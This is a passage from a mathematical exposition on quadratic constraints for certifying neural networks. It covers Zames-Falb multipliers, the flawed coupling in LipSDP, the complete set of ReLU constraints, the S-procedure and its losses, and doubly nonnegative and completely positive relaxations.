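$$T = \begin{bmatrix} \lambda_{12} + \lambda_{13} & -\lambda_{12} & -\lambda_{13} \\ -\lambda_{12} & \lambda_{12} + \lambda_{23} & -\lambda_{23} \\ -\lambda_{13} & -\lambda_{23} & \lambda_{13} + \lambda_{23} \end{bmatrix}.$$

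The off-diagonal entries are never positive, and every row sums to zero.

### Doubly hyperdominant matrices and Zames-Falb multipliers

If $\varphi(0) = 0$, the origin lies on the graph of $\varphi$, and a neuron's sector inequality is the joint inequality between its point on the graph and the origin. Adding these sector inequalities, with multipliers $\lambda_{ii} \ge 0$, increases the diagonal of $T$, so the row sums become nonnegative instead of zero. Control theorists call a matrix doubly hyperdominant if its off-diagonal entries are nonpositive and all its row and column sums are nonnegative.

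For slopes in $[0,1]$, the weighted sum simplifies to $w^\top Q (v - w) \ge 0$ with $Q = T$. A theorem of Willems from 1971 extends this inequality to every doubly hyperdominant $Q$, symmetric or not, as Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Stability and Performance Analysis of Discrete-Time ReLU Recurrent Neural Networks*, explain. Neither $w$ nor $v - w$ can decrease as $v$ increases, so the entries of the two vectors come in the same order. The rearrangement inequality then applies: multiplying two lists entry by entry gives the largest total when both have the same order. With $r = v - w$, shifting one list by one place gives

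$$w_1(r_1 - r_2) + w_2(r_2 - r_3) + w_3(r_3 - r_1) \ge 0 .$$

No weighted sum of the pairwise inequalities equals this one, because their matrices are all symmetric and this one is not. Kulkarni and Safonov proved in 2002 that doubly hyperdominant matrices give the largest class of constraints for slope-restricted functions through the origin. (The notation section of the recurrent-network paper misprints the definition, with nonnegative off-diagonal entries. With ones off the diagonal and zeros on it, ReLU at $v = (1, -1)$ would give $-1$.)

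The argument also applies to one nonlinearity in a feedback loop at successive times, since $v(0), v(1), v(2), \dots$ all pass through the same function. If the multiplier for two time steps depends only on how far apart they are, the result is a discrete-time Zames-Falb multiplier. A simple case, starting from $r(-1) = 0$, is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{K} w(k)\big(r(k) - h\, r(k-1)\big) \ge 0, \qquad 0 \le h \le 1,$$

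and it holds for every $K$. One-step constraints of this kind, called off-by-one IQCs, are useful for estimating regions of attraction. The multiplier that Megretski and Rantzer used to improve on the circle and Popov criteria is the continuous-time version.

### Which pairs are worth coupling

Fazlyab and colleagues include the matrix $T$ in DeepSDP, their semidefinite program for bounding a network's outputs. They compare a deep network to a dynamical system whose time steps are the layers, so coupling neurons in different layers resembles coupling different time steps.

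Their experiments with randomly generated ReLU networks fit this comparison. Removing the coupling between neurons of the same layer did not loosen the bounds, while coupling across layers was "very effective". In one test, they enclosed the outputs of networks with two inputs and 10 neurons per layer in a six-sided polygon. Coupling made the polygon tighter, especially for deep networks. The size of the gain is hard to judge because they show the polygons without giving their areas. Trained networks may also behave differently from random ones.

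A network with $n$ hidden neurons has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs of neurons, each with its own multiplier, so 200 hidden neurons add 19,900 unknowns. Fazlyab and colleagues found that most of the pairs were redundant, but they could not tell in advance which ones would help.

### Where coupling fails

It is tempting to use the same matrix $T$ when comparing two evaluations of a network, with $\Delta v$ and $\Delta w$ in place of $v$ and $w$. The resulting inequality is false. Suppose that between two inputs, the pre-activation of ReLU neuron 1 moves from $-2$ to $-1$ and that of neuron 2 from $0$ to $0.5$. Then $\Delta v = (1,\, 0.5)$ and $\Delta w = (0,\, 0.5)$, and the coupled expression is

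$$(\Delta w_1 - \Delta w_2)\big((\Delta v_1 - \Delta v_2) - (\Delta w_1 - \Delta w_2)\big) = (-0.5)(0.5 + 0.5) = -0.5 .$$

No single function maps each neuron's input increment to its output increment. A change $\delta$ in neuron $i$'s pre-activation $v_i$ changes its output by $\varphi(v_i + \delta) - \varphi(v_i)$, which depends on $v_i$. Neuron 1 starts at $-2$, so an increase smaller than 2 leaves its output unchanged, while neuron 2 starts at 0, so any increase raises its output by the same amount. Each neuron satisfies its own slope inequality, but the two points $(\Delta v_i, \Delta w_i)$ lie on the graphs of different functions.

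*Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, 2019) makes this mistake in LipSDP, its method for bounding Lipschitz constants by semidefinite programming. The proof shifts $\varphi$ to each neuron's starting value, then applies the lemma for repeated nonlinearities as if the shifted functions were all the same.

The published correction came from Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020), in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds*. Their counterexample is a network with two $\tanh$ neurons,

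$$f(x) = \tanh(x+1) - \tanh(x-1) - \tfrac12,$$

which approximates the cosine between $-\pi/2$ and $\pi/2$ to within 0.0843. Its steepest slope is about 0.93, yet LipSDP with $T = (e_1 - e_2)(e_1 - e_2)^\top$ accepts any positive number, however small, as a Lipschitz bound. Both pre-activations change by the same amount when $x$ changes, so $\Delta v_1 - \Delta v_2 = 0$. The false inequality then forces $\Delta w_1 = \Delta w_2$, which would make $f$ constant. Pauli and colleagues also give a pair of ReLU neurons that violates the lemma directly. The expression they evaluate equals $-3$, not $-2$ as printed, but the conclusion is the same.

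Their remedy is to make $T$ diagonal, which removes the coupling. Only the LipSDP-Network variant used coupling, so the other two remain valid. Fazlyab and colleagues had reported that the bounds from the fully coupled program nearly matched a simple lower bound on the Lipschitz constant. This match is no longer evidence of accuracy, because a false constraint can push a bound below the true value. DeepSDP is unaffected because it couples values from a single evaluation.

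The same problem arises in stability proofs when the biases are nonzero. The deviations of neurons $i$ and $j$ from an equilibrium pass through activation functions shifted to $v_{*i}$ and $v_{*j}$. These shifted functions generally differ, so $T$ cannot be used to couple the deviations.

### Every quadratic constraint that ReLU satisfies

ReLU satisfies many coupled constraints that other slope-restricted functions violate. Write $q = w - v$. For ReLU, $w$ and $q$ contain the positive and negative parts of $v$, so their entries are nonnegative and $w_i q_i = 0$ for every neuron. The joint inequality for two ReLU neurons therefore becomes

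$$(w_1 - w_2)(q_2 - q_1) = w_1 q_2 + w_2 q_1 \ge 0 .$$

Each product on the right is nonnegative, so an analyst can give each one a separate multiplier. The products $w_1 w_2$ and $q_1 q_2$ are also nonnegative, which gives two more constraints.

Vahedi Noori and colleagues found the complete set of such constraints, meaning all the symmetric matrices $M$ for which

$$\begin{bmatrix} v \\ w \end{bmatrix}^\top M \begin{bmatrix} v \\ w \end{bmatrix} \ge 0 \quad \text{whenever } w = \mathrm{ReLU}(v) .$$

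They sort the inputs by sign pattern. Let $D$ be a diagonal matrix with $1$ for each active neuron and $-1$ for each inactive one, and let $s_i = |v_i|$. Then $v = Ds$ and $w = \tfrac12(I + D)s$, and the quadratic form equals $s^\top M_D\, s$ with

$$M_D = \begin{bmatrix} D \\ \tfrac12 (I + D) \end{bmatrix}^\top M \begin{bmatrix} D \\ \tfrac12 (I + D) \end{bmatrix}.$$

The entries of $s$ are always nonnegative, so $M_D$ only has to be copositive, which means that $s^\top M_D\, s \ge 0$ for every $s$ with nonnegative entries. This condition is weaker than positive semidefiniteness. By the theorem, ReLU satisfies the constraint defined by $M$ if and only if $M_D$ is copositive for all $2^n$ sign patterns.

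We can prove this by writing any input $v$ as $Ds$, where $s$ has nonnegative entries. ReLU maps this input to $\tfrac12(I+D)s$, so the quadratic form equals $s^\top M_D\, s$. If every $M_D$ is copositive, this value is nonnegative for every $v$. Conversely, if some $M_D$ is not copositive, then $s^\top M_D\, s$ is negative for some $s$ with nonnegative entries, and the input $v = Ds$ violates the constraint.

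With one neuron and $M$ with rows $(a, b)$ and $(b, c)$, the conditions are $a \ge 0$ for the inactive case and $a + 2b + c \ge 0$ for the active case. With two neurons, the constraint $2 w_1 w_2 \ge 0$ gives, when both are active,

$$M_D = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{bmatrix}.$$

This matrix is copositive but not positive semidefinite, since $s = (1, -1)$ gives $-2$.

### ReLU and its flipped copy

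Quadratic forms without the constant 1 cannot distinguish ReLU from the flipped ReLU, $\min(0, v)$, because their values do not change when $v$ and $w$ both change sign. Both functions therefore satisfy the complete set. Vahedi Noori and colleagues also state that no other function does.

The set contains $w_i q_i \ge 0$ and $-w_i q_i \ge 0$, so at every input each neuron has $w_i = 0$ or $q_i = 0$. It also contains $w_i w_j \ge 0$, $q_i q_j \ge 0$ and $w_i q_j \ge 0$ for $i \ne j$. All the nonzero entries of $w$ and $q$ must therefore have the same sign. The output is that of ReLU if they are positive and that of the flipped ReLU if they are negative.

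The converse needs two assumptions that the theorem leaves out. First, there must be at least two neurons, because for a single neuron the zero function and the identity also satisfy every constraint. The second assumption must restrict how the function varies with its input. The constraints apply to one input vector at a time, so a function that equals ReLU at some inputs and the flipped ReLU at others satisfies them all. Continuity excludes such functions, because ReLU and the flipped ReLU agree only at $v = 0$. The published proof assumes instead that each output depends only on its own pre-activation, which is also enough.

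For a feedback loop without biases, a stability analysis doesn't need to distinguish ReLU, max(0, x), from its flipped copy, min(0, x). Reversing the sign of every signal turns one loop into the other, so either both are stable or neither is. The distinction matters when bounding the outputs of a network with biases, so DeepSDP keeps the constant 1 in its quadratic constraints.

### The cost of completeness

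Testing whether a matrix is copositive is co-NP-complete, so Vahedi Noori and colleagues instead require the matrix to be the sum of a positive semidefinite matrix and one with nonnegative entries. This relaxation is exact for matrices with up to four rows, but not for larger ones.

They tested the complete set on a loop with four states and four ReLU neurons, in which a factor $\alpha$ scales the neurons' effect. They compared it with a set that requires less computation and combines the equations $w_i q_i = 0$ with a single copositive matrix acting on the eight entries of $q$ and $w$. With this second set, they could prove stability only for $\alpha$ below 0.699, compared with about 1.10 for the complete set. The complete set also gave smaller bounds on the induced $\ell_2$ gain, the largest possible ratio of the output signal's norm to the disturbance's norm. Computing 20 gain bounds took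 22.1 seconds with the complete set and 17.5 seconds with the second set.

Adding doubly hyperdominant constraints to the cheaper set changed nothing, as they had proved. For ReLU,

$$w^\top Q(v - w) = -\sum_{i \ne j} Q_{ij}\, w_i q_j,$$

which is a sum of products that the cheaper set already contains. The conditions on row and column sums are not even needed.

The relaxation explains the gap between 0.699 and 1.10 better than the explanation Vahedi Noori and colleagues give, which is that the set that takes less computation lacks some valid constraints. If $M$ belongs to the complete set, adding a tiny positive multiple of the identity makes the form strictly positive at every nonzero input-output pair of ReLU. Adding a large enough multiple of $\sum_i w_i q_i$ then makes it nonnegative for all nonnegative $w$ and $q$, whether or not $w_i q_i = 0$. The slightly changed $M$ therefore belongs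 to the other set, and a strict LMI still holds after a small enough change. With exact copositivity tests, the two sets would certify the same values of $\alpha$. In the experiment, the relaxation was exact for the sixteen 4-by-4 matrices of the complete set but not for the 8-by-8 matrix of the other set. The improvement thus comes from treating each sign pattern separately, much as branch and bound does.

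The number of patterns limits the method to small problems, since thirty neurons have more than a billion. Khalife and colleagues consider that using the complete set for all the neurons of a network takes too much computation, so they divide the neurons into blocks and give each block its own copositive matrix, with the same relaxation. A block can contain neurons from several layers, and coupling neurons across layers helped in the DeepSDP experiments.

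### Valid coupling between two evaluations

The complete set also determines which coupled constraints on increments hold. Evaluating $n$ ReLU neurons at two inputs is the same as evaluating $2n$ neurons once, and $\Delta v$ and $\Delta w$ are linear functions of the inputs and outputs of these $2n$ neurons. The theorem therefore gives $2^{2n} = 4^n$ copositivity conditions, one for each pair of sign patterns.

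While studying these conditions, Vahedi Noori and colleagues found a new coupled constraint:

$$(\Delta v_1 - \Delta v_2)^2 + 2\,\Delta w_1 \Delta w_2 \ge 0 .$$

Each $\Delta w_i$ lies between 0 and $\Delta v_i$. If $\Delta v_1$ and $\Delta v_2$ have the same sign, $\Delta w_1 \Delta w_2$ is nonnegative and the claim is immediate. If they have opposite signs, $\Delta w_1 \Delta w_2 \ge \Delta v_1 \Delta v_2$, so the left side of the claimed inequality is at least $\Delta v_1^2 + \Delta v_2^2$. For the increments that violated the LipSDP coupling, the left side is $0.25$. The proof uses only the slope bounds, so the inequality also holds for two different activation functions with slopes in $[0,1]$.

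Their numerical test was a ReLU network with three inputs, hidden layers of two neurons and one neuron, and two outputs:

| Incremental constraints | Lipschitz bound | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Slope inequalities for single neurons | 1.2528 | 0.3 s |
| The same plus the new coupled constraint | 1.2528 | 0.3 s |
| Complete set | 1.1817 | 3.6 s |

The largest ratio among ten million random pairs of inputs was also 1.1817, so the complete set gives the exact answer to four decimals. The slope of the network's steepest linear piece, where all three neurons are active, is also 1.1817 when computed from the weights. The new constraint did not help here, so something else in the complete set must account for the 6% improvement.

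### Recurrent networks with ReLU

In a recurrent network, each neuron applies ReLU at every time step, so coupled constraints can link different time steps as well as different neurons. Vahedi Noori and colleagues do this by lifting, which means treating $N$ consecutive steps as one step. A network with $n$ neurons becomes one with $nN$ neurons and the same number of states. A quadratic Lyapunov function then has to decrease only once every $N$ steps.

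The test loop has a single neuron and the linear part $(2z + 0.92)/(z^2 - 0.5z)$, a discrete-time transfer function in $z$. A gain $\alpha$ multiplies the feedback. The table lists the largest $\alpha$ for which stability could be proved with each set of constraints.

| Steps in one lift, $N$ | 1 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU constraints | 0.652 | 0.652 | 4.30 | 33.5 | 181.5 |
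| Doubly hyperdominant constraints | 0.652 | 0.652 | 0.864 | 0.882 | 0.891 |

The function $\varphi(v) = v$ has slope 1 and makes the loop unstable at $\alpha = 1.087$, so no method that assumes only slopes in $[0,1]$ can certify stability beyond that value. A search over Zames-Falb multipliers certifies stability up to it. The ReLU constraints certify stability for much larger $\alpha$ because they exclude $\varphi(v) = v$.

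At $N = 1$ they cannot do so, because with one neuron and one time step the constraints allow both $w = 0$ and $w = v$, whatever the sign of $v$. A quadratic Lyapunov function is convex, so if it decreases for both values, it also decreases for every value between them. This is the circle criterion, and the two rows of the table start from the same number.

Vahedi Noori and colleagues checked their result by simulating the loop at $\alpha = 100$ from 20 random initial states, all of which converged to zero. In fact the loop is stable for every $\alpha \ge 0$, as a hand calculation shows. After the first step it obeys

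$$v(k+1) = \tfrac12 v(k) - \alpha\big(2w(k) + 0.92\, w(k-1)\big) .$$

If $v(k) \le 0$, then $w(k) = 0$ and $v(k+1) \le 0$, so $v$ never becomes positive again, and from the next step on it halves each time. If $v$ stays positive forever, each value is at most half the one before. The certified limit of 181.5 is therefore still conservative. Each additional step in the lift raises it, though, and every search took only about five seconds.

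The second example has four states and two neurons. With $N = 1$, the bound on the induced $\ell_2$ gain was 7.56 with ReLU constraints and 34.4 with doubly hyperdominant ones. At $N = 6$, the bounds were 3.13 and 4.26, and both were still falling as $N$ increased.

Later work replaces lifting with IQCs that use a filter to store past inputs and outputs. *Discrete-Time Stability Analysis of ReLU Feedback Systems via Integral Quadratic Constraints* (2025) derived such a constraint for a scalar ReLU, and left open whether the complete set could produce more of them. Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues (2026) extended the result to repeated ReLU in *Integral Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU*. Their constraints hold over every finite time interval, so a Lyapunov argument can use them directly, and they include all the corresponding constraints for repeated slope-restricted functions. The paper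 also proved that the best gain bound never gets worse when the filter stores more steps. In its numerical example, a small recurrent network, the new constraints gave tighter bounds than the existing ones.

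## The S-procedure and what it loses

The S-procedure proves that a set of quadratic inequalities implies another by finding a suitable weighted sum of them. A proof found this way is always valid, but some true implications have no such proof. The circle criterion and the bound on $\tanh(x+1) - \tanh(x)$ in the previous section both use the S-procedure. *A Survey of the S-Lemma* (Pólik and Terlaky, 2007) traces the idea to Lur'e and Postnikov, and the name to an auxiliary matrix $S$ (for stability) in a book by Aizerman and Gantmacher.

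### From a weighted sum to a matrix inequality

Let $q_0, q_1, \dots, q_m$ be quadratic functions of a vector $x$. The claim to prove is that $q_0(x) \ge 0$ at every $x$ where $q_1(x), \dots, q_m(x)$ are all nonnegative. The S-procedure looks for multipliers $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_m \ge 0$ with

$$q_0(x) - \sum_{i=1}^m \lambda_i\, q_i(x) \ge 0 \quad \text{for all } x .$$

If such multipliers exist, the claim follows, because $q_0(x) \ge \sum_i \lambda_i q_i(x) \ge 0$ at any $x$ where every $q_i(x)$ is nonnegative.

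With $z = (x, 1)$ and $q_i(x) = z^\top M_i z$, the condition on the multipliers becomes the LMI

$$M_0 - \sum_{i=1}^m \lambda_i M_i \succeq 0 .$$

This matrix inequality covers all vectors $z$, including those whose last entry is not 1. Ahmadi and Hall (2017), in *ORF 523 Lecture 12*, show that including these extra vectors does not make the condition stricter, because one can rescale $z$ if its last entry is nonzero and use continuity if it is zero. To bound a quadratic function $J$ from above, one sets $q_0 = \gamma - J$, and the solver minimises $\gamma$ while choosing the multipliers.

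### One constraint

Yakubovich proved in 1971 that the converse also holds for $m = 1$, provided that some point $\bar x$ satisfies $q_1(\bar x) > 0$. This result, called the S-lemma, means that if the implication is true, there is a multiplier that proves it, even when neither function is convex.

Yakubovich's proof, which Pólik and Terlaky reproduce, is geometric. Suppose that $q_0$ and $q_1$ have only second-order terms. By a theorem of Dines, the points $(q_0(x), q_1(x))$ then fill a convex set in the plane. If the implication is true, this set contains no point whose first coordinate is negative and whose second is nonnegative, so a line through the origin separates the set from that quadrant. In formulas, there are $c_0, c_1 \ge 0$, not both zero, with

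$$c_0\, q_0(x) - c_1\, q_1(x) \ge 0 \quad \text{for all } x .$$

If $c_0$ were zero, the left side would be negative at $\bar x$. So $c_0 > 0$, and $\lambda = c_1/c_0$ is the multiplier. General quadratics reduce to this case with one extra variable that stands in for the constant 1.

Ahmadi and Hall show why the strictly feasible point $\bar x$ is needed. Let $q_1(x) = -x^2$ and $q_0(x) = x - x^2$. The constraint $q_1(x) \ge 0$ allows only $x = 0$, where $q_0 = 0$, so the implication is true. An S-procedure proof would need a multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$ with $(\lambda - 1)x^2 + x \ge 0$ for all $x$, but this fails just to the left of zero for every $\lambda$. The slightly weaker claim $q_0(x) \ge -\epsilon$ has a proof with $\lambda = 1 + 1/(4\epsilon)$, so a solver would approach the right answer with ever larger multipliers.

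The circle criterion uses a single sector constraint, so the S-lemma applies to it. If some quadratic $V$ decreases at every nonzero pair $(x, w)$ that the sector allows, the LMI has a solution. When the criterion fails to certify part of a loop's stable range, as in Megretski and Rantzer's example, the loss comes from the sector and the restriction to quadratic Lyapunov functions, not from the weighted sum.

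### Several constraints

The image of three or more quadratic functions need not be convex, and then there may be no plane to separate it from the forbidden region. Pólik and Terlaky give a simple example:

$$u^2 \ge 1, \quad v^2 \ge 1, \quad u \ge 0, \quad v \ge 0 \quad \Longrightarrow \quad uv \ge 1 .$$

No weighted sum proves this or any lower bound on $uv$. If we subtract nonnegative multiples of the four constraints from $uv + c$ and set $u = t$, $v = -t$, the coefficient of $t^2$ is $-1$ minus the sum of the first two constraints' multipliers. The expression is therefore negative for large $t$, whatever the value of $c$.

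The S-procedure loses nothing with several constraints in some special cases. One is when all the functions are weighted sums of squares, because substituting $s_i = x_i^2$ makes the problem linear. Another is when there are two constraints and the functions are real quadratic forms in at least three variables, provided both constraints can hold strictly at one point and some combination of the three matrices is positive definite. *S-Lemma with Equality and Its Applications* (Xia, 2014) recounts that Fradkov and Yakubovich proved a lossless result for two constraints in complex variables. These results seldom help with a network of hundreds of neurons, because it has at least one constraint per neuron and dense weight matrices.

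### The dual view

Every semidefinite program has a dual, and here the dual shows exactly what the weighted sum cannot rule out. Write $J(x) = z^\top M_J z$, and let $\langle M, Z\rangle$ be the sum of the products of matching entries of two matrices. The dual of minimising $\gamma$ is

$$\text{maximise } \langle M_J, Z\rangle \quad \text{subject to} \quad \langle M_i, Z\rangle \ge 0, \quad Z = \begin{bmatrix} X & x \\ x^\top & 1 \end{bmatrix} \succeq 0 .$$

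If $Z$ is a rank-one matrix $zz^\top$, then $\langle M_i, Z\rangle = z^\top M_i z$, and the problem is the original one of maximising $J$ under the quadratic constraints. The dual drops only the rank condition, so it is an SDP relaxation of a quadratic program. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang started from this relaxation in 2018, while DeepSDP starts from the multipliers.

Any positive semidefinite $Z$ with a 1 in the corner is the average of $zz^\top$ over some probability distribution on $x$. The relaxation therefore maximises the average of $J$ over all distributions for which each constraint holds on average. In the $uv$ example, let $(u, v)$ be $(t, -t)$ or $(-t, t)$ with equal probability. For $t \ge 1$, all four constraints hold on average, but the average of $uv$ is $-t^2$.

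This gives another proof of the S-lemma. Pólik and Terlaky show that if a single constraint holds on average, one can split $Z$ into rank-one pieces that each satisfy it. At least one piece then does as well on the objective as $Z$. With two constraints, pieces that satisfy one constraint may violate the other.

The two optimal values can differ in degenerate cases. *Tight Semidefinite Relaxations for Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks* (Azuma, Kim and Yamashita, 2025) states that the values are equal if both problems have optimal solutions and the set of optimal multipliers is bounded.

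### Weak constraints or a weak argument

A bound can be loose because the constraints allow input-output pairs that the activation function never produces. It can also be loose because the constraints imply a tighter bound that the weighted sum cannot prove.

Take a $\tanh$ neuron with $v \in [-3, 3]$ and only the sector $[0,1]$. Since the sector allows $w = 3$ at $v = 3$, where the true output is $0.995$, no method that uses these constraints alone can prove a bound below 3. The S-procedure reaches that limit:

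$$3 - w = \tfrac13\, w(v - w) + \tfrac16\,(9 - v^2) + \tfrac1{12}(2w - v - 3)^2 + \tfrac1{12}(v - 3)^2 .$$

The whole loss comes from the sector, and the cure is a tighter description of $\tanh$.

For ReLU, by contrast, the three conditions describe the graph exactly, so any looseness comes from the weighted sum. The way to reduce it is to add constraints that follow logically from the others but can't be derived as a weighted sum of them.

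### One ReLU neuron

Let $y = \max(0, x)$ with $x \in [-1, 3]$, and bound $y - \tfrac34 x$ from above. The true maximum is $\tfrac34$, which occurs at both ends of the interval. The constraints are

$$(x+1)(3-x) \ge 0, \qquad y^2 = xy, \qquad y \ge 0, \qquad y \ge x ,$$

and the interval constraint is the same as $x^2 \le 2x + 3$.

To find a proof, start from a square and substitute the constraints:

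$$0 \le (2y - x - 2)^2 = 4(y^2 - xy) + x^2 + 4x + 4 - 8y \le 6x + 7 - 8y .$$

Dividing by 8 gives $y - \tfrac34 x \le \tfrac78$.

No other choice of multipliers does better. To see why, suppose a neuron has input 3 and output $\tfrac52$ with probability $\tfrac38$, and input $-1$ and output $\tfrac12$ with probability $\tfrac58$. Neither point lies on the graph of ReLU, since the first output is too low and the second too high. But $y(y - x)$ equals $-\tfrac54$ at the first point and $\tfrac34$ at the second, so the errors cancel and its average is zero. Both inputs lie in the interval, the average input is $\tfrac12$ and the average output is $\tfrac54$, so every constraint holds on average. The average of $y - \tfrac34x$ is $\tfrac78$.

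The linear triangle relaxation gives the correct bound, because its upper line $y \le \tfrac34(x+1)$ is equivalent to $y - \tfrac34x \le \tfrac34$. A linear method that takes little compute can thus give a tighter bound than a semidefinite one, even though the latter starts from an exact description of ReLU.

Two redundant constraints close the gap. Since $x + 1$, $3 - x$, $y$ and $y - x$ are all nonnegative, so are their products, and in particular

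$$(x+1)(y - x) \ge 0, \qquad (3 - x)\,y \ge 0 .$$

Now the upper line of the triangle has a proof. Using $y^2 = xy$,

$$3(x+1) - 4y = 3\left(x + 1 - \tfrac43 y\right)^2 + 3(x+1)(y-x) + \tfrac13(3-x)\,y \ge 0 .$$

The pair of false neurons no longer qualifies, because $(x+1)(y-x)$ equals $-2$ at one of them and $0$ at the other. Branch and bound would also give $\tfrac34$, but it would require solving two problems instead of one.

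Verification researchers have used both kinds of repair. In 2021, Batten, Kouvaros and colleagues added the triangle's upper line directly to a semidefinite relaxation, after observing that the semidefinite relaxation was sometimes looser than the linear one. *Tight Neural Network Verification via Semidefinite Relaxations and Linear Reformulations* (Lan, Lomuscio and Zheng, 2022) added products of linear inequalities step by step. This raised the share of certified cases from 0% to 82% on digit classifiers with about 10,000 neurons.

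### When a single layer loses nothing

Azuma and colleagues study when DeepSDP is exact for a network with one hidden layer and a bound on the output alone. Their setting excludes the bound above, which also involves the input. They use the dual relaxation, which replaces each neuron's value with a vector. If the optimal vectors all lie along one line, the solution has rank one and the bound is exact.

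For a single neuron they give a sufficient condition, and some condition is necessary. If $x \in [-5, 1]$, then $x^2 \le 5 - 4x$. The same square as before gives $8y \le x^2 + 4x + 4 \le 9$, hence $y \le \tfrac98$. The S-procedure cannot prove a smaller bound from these constraints, although the true maximum is 1. In general, for pre-activations between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$, the bound on the largest output is exact when $l \ge -3u$ and too large otherwise. It is exact on $[-1, 3]$, so the loss there appears only in claims that relate the output to the input. Such relations matter in a larger network, where several neurons share an input.

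When the input set is a box and the first weight matrix is diagonal, every neuron has its own input. The problem then splits into single-neuron problems, and the single-neuron condition determines whether the bound is exact.

Azuma and colleagues also state that the bound is always exact when the input set is a ball. A small network contradicts this. Let $a_1, a_2, a_3$ be unit vectors in the plane at angles of 0, 60 and 120 degrees, and let

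$$f(x) = |a_1^\top x| + |a_2^\top x| + |a_3^\top x|, \qquad \|x\| \le 1 ,$$

with each absolute value made from two ReLUs. The true maximum is 2. Now let $x$ be $(1,0)$, $(-1,0)$, $(0,1)$ or $(0,-1)$ with equal probability, and replace each absolute value by the constant $1/\sqrt2$. The square of $a_i^\top x$ averages $\tfrac12$, which is also the square of $1/\sqrt2$, so the ReLU equations hold on average. The relaxation therefore allows an output of $3/\sqrt2 \approx 2.12$. With arbitrary vectors $a_i$, the exact maximum is the greatest length of a signed sum $\pm a_1 \pm \dots \pm a_n$. Finding it is NP-hard, so a polynomial-time method that was always exact would imply P = NP.

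### An exact convex formulation

One could address the problem that constraints hold only on average by imposing stronger conditions on the distribution. Brown, Schmerling and colleagues (2022) show how to do this for ReLU networks whose inputs lie in a bounded polytope in *A Unified View of SDP-based Neural Network Verification through Completely Positive Programming*. The resulting problem is convex and has the same optimal value as the original.

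They describe each neuron by $w$ and $q = w - v$, as in the previous section, and give each input inequality a slack variable, which measures how far the inequality is from being tight. All these quantities are nonnegative. Stack them in a vector $\lambda$ (here a vector of neuron values, not of multipliers) and let

$$Z = \begin{bmatrix} \Lambda & \lambda \\ \lambda^\top & 1 \end{bmatrix}.$$

The formulation requires $Z$ to be completely positive, meaning a sum of terms $zz^\top$ in which every vector $z$ has only nonnegative entries.

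Each linear equation $a^\top\lambda = b$ in the network enters as two constraints. One requires $a^\top\lambda$ to average $b$, and the other requires $(a^\top\lambda)^2$ to average $b^2$. The variance of $a^\top\lambda$ is then zero, so the equation holds at every point of the distribution. This works for any positive semidefinite $Z$, so linear equations never cause loss.

Complete positivity is needed to make the inequalities hold in every term. The ReLU equation requires $w_i q_i$ to average zero. If $w_i$ and $q_i$ are nonnegative in every term, their products are nonnegative too, so each product must be zero. Every term is then an actual pass through the network, up to scale. The two false neurons in the earlier example violate nonnegativity, since $q = -\tfrac12$ at the point $(3, \tfrac52)$.

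However, even testing whether a matrix is completely positive is NP-hard. In terms of multipliers, the remainder of the weighted sum now only has to be copositive instead of positive semidefinite, but copositivity is hard to test, as the previous section described.

### The doubly nonnegative relaxation

A tractable compromise is to require that $Z$ be doubly nonnegative, meaning that it is positive semidefinite and all its entries are nonnegative. Since the entries of $Z$ are averages of products, requiring them to be nonnegative means that the product of any two nonnegative quantities is nonnegative on average.

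| Condition on $Z$ | What the distribution must satisfy | Bound | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive semidefinite | The listed constraints, on average | Loosest | Polynomial |
| Doubly nonnegative | Also all pairwise products, on average | Between | Polynomial, with many more constraints |
| Completely positive | Nonnegativity in every term | Exact | NP-hard |

Brown and colleagues note that the last two conditions coincide for matrices with up to four rows. This explains why products closed the one-neuron gap. The four quantities $y$, $y - x$, $x + 1$ and $3 - x$ are nonnegative, and the last two add up to 4, so constants can be written in terms of them. The averages of their products form a 4-by-4 matrix. If the relaxation includes all six pairwise products, every quadratic bound on that neuron is exact, and the upper line of the triangle always follows. A network with more neurons needs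 a larger matrix, and exactness is no longer guaranteed.

DeepSDP includes only some of these products, by coupling neurons. It lacks products of a neuron's output with an input bound, such as $(3-x)y$.

Brown and colleagues measured the effect on 100 random networks with two inputs, 10 hidden neurons and one output. The doubly nonnegative relaxation was often exact. Without the nonnegativity constraint on $\Lambda$, its relative error ranged from 243 to 51,000. DeepSDP and the method of Batten and colleagues had far smaller errors and were sometimes exact, but their median gaps were orders of magnitude larger than that of the doubly nonnegative relaxation. The relaxation of Raghunathan and colleagues was never exact.

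### Solving it at scale

Interior-point solvers quickly run out of memory on doubly nonnegative programs. In *(DNN)^2*, Zhang, Papalia and colleagues (2026) replace the $n$-by-$n$ matrix $Z$ with $YY^\top$, where $Y$ has only two columns. This Burer-Monteiro factorisation cuts the unknowns from about $n^2$ to $2n$, but it makes the problem nonconvex. A solver may therefore stop at a local optimum, whose value is not a valid bound.

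Zhang and colleagues therefore look for a proof of global optimality after finding a solution. Multipliers at the solution define a matrix $S$, which is the remainder of a weighted sum, and if $S \succeq 0$ the solution is globally optimal. In earlier work on other relaxations the multipliers were unique, so one check was enough. Here the many nonnegativity constraints allow a whole family of valid multipliers, and the solver may return ones that fail the check even though others would pass. They therefore search the family for the multipliers that maximize the smallest eigenvalue of $S$.

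On Brown and colleagues' 10-neuron networks, the method matched a mixed-integer solver's exact answer in 95% of cases. They then varied the width and depth, testing 100 random networks per configuration. The doubly nonnegative relaxation itself was exact to within $10^{-4}$ in all but two instances. The two-column solver found its global optimum in 84% to 100% of cases, depending on the configuration, and no suboptimal solution passed the check. In 0.075% of cases, the bound was right but the search for multipliers timed out.

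In a separate timing test on toy networks with $k$ hidden layers of $k$ neurons, the interior-point solver ran out of memory at $k = 11$, while the running time of the factorised version grew much more slowly. That comparison excludes the time spent searching for multipliers, which requires solving a semidefinite program as large as the one the factorisation avoids. Zhang and colleagues leave a faster search to future work. All their tightness tests used random networks with two inputs, and they say it is open whether the relaxation is exact as often for larger, trained networks.

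## Certifying a network's output set with DeepSDP

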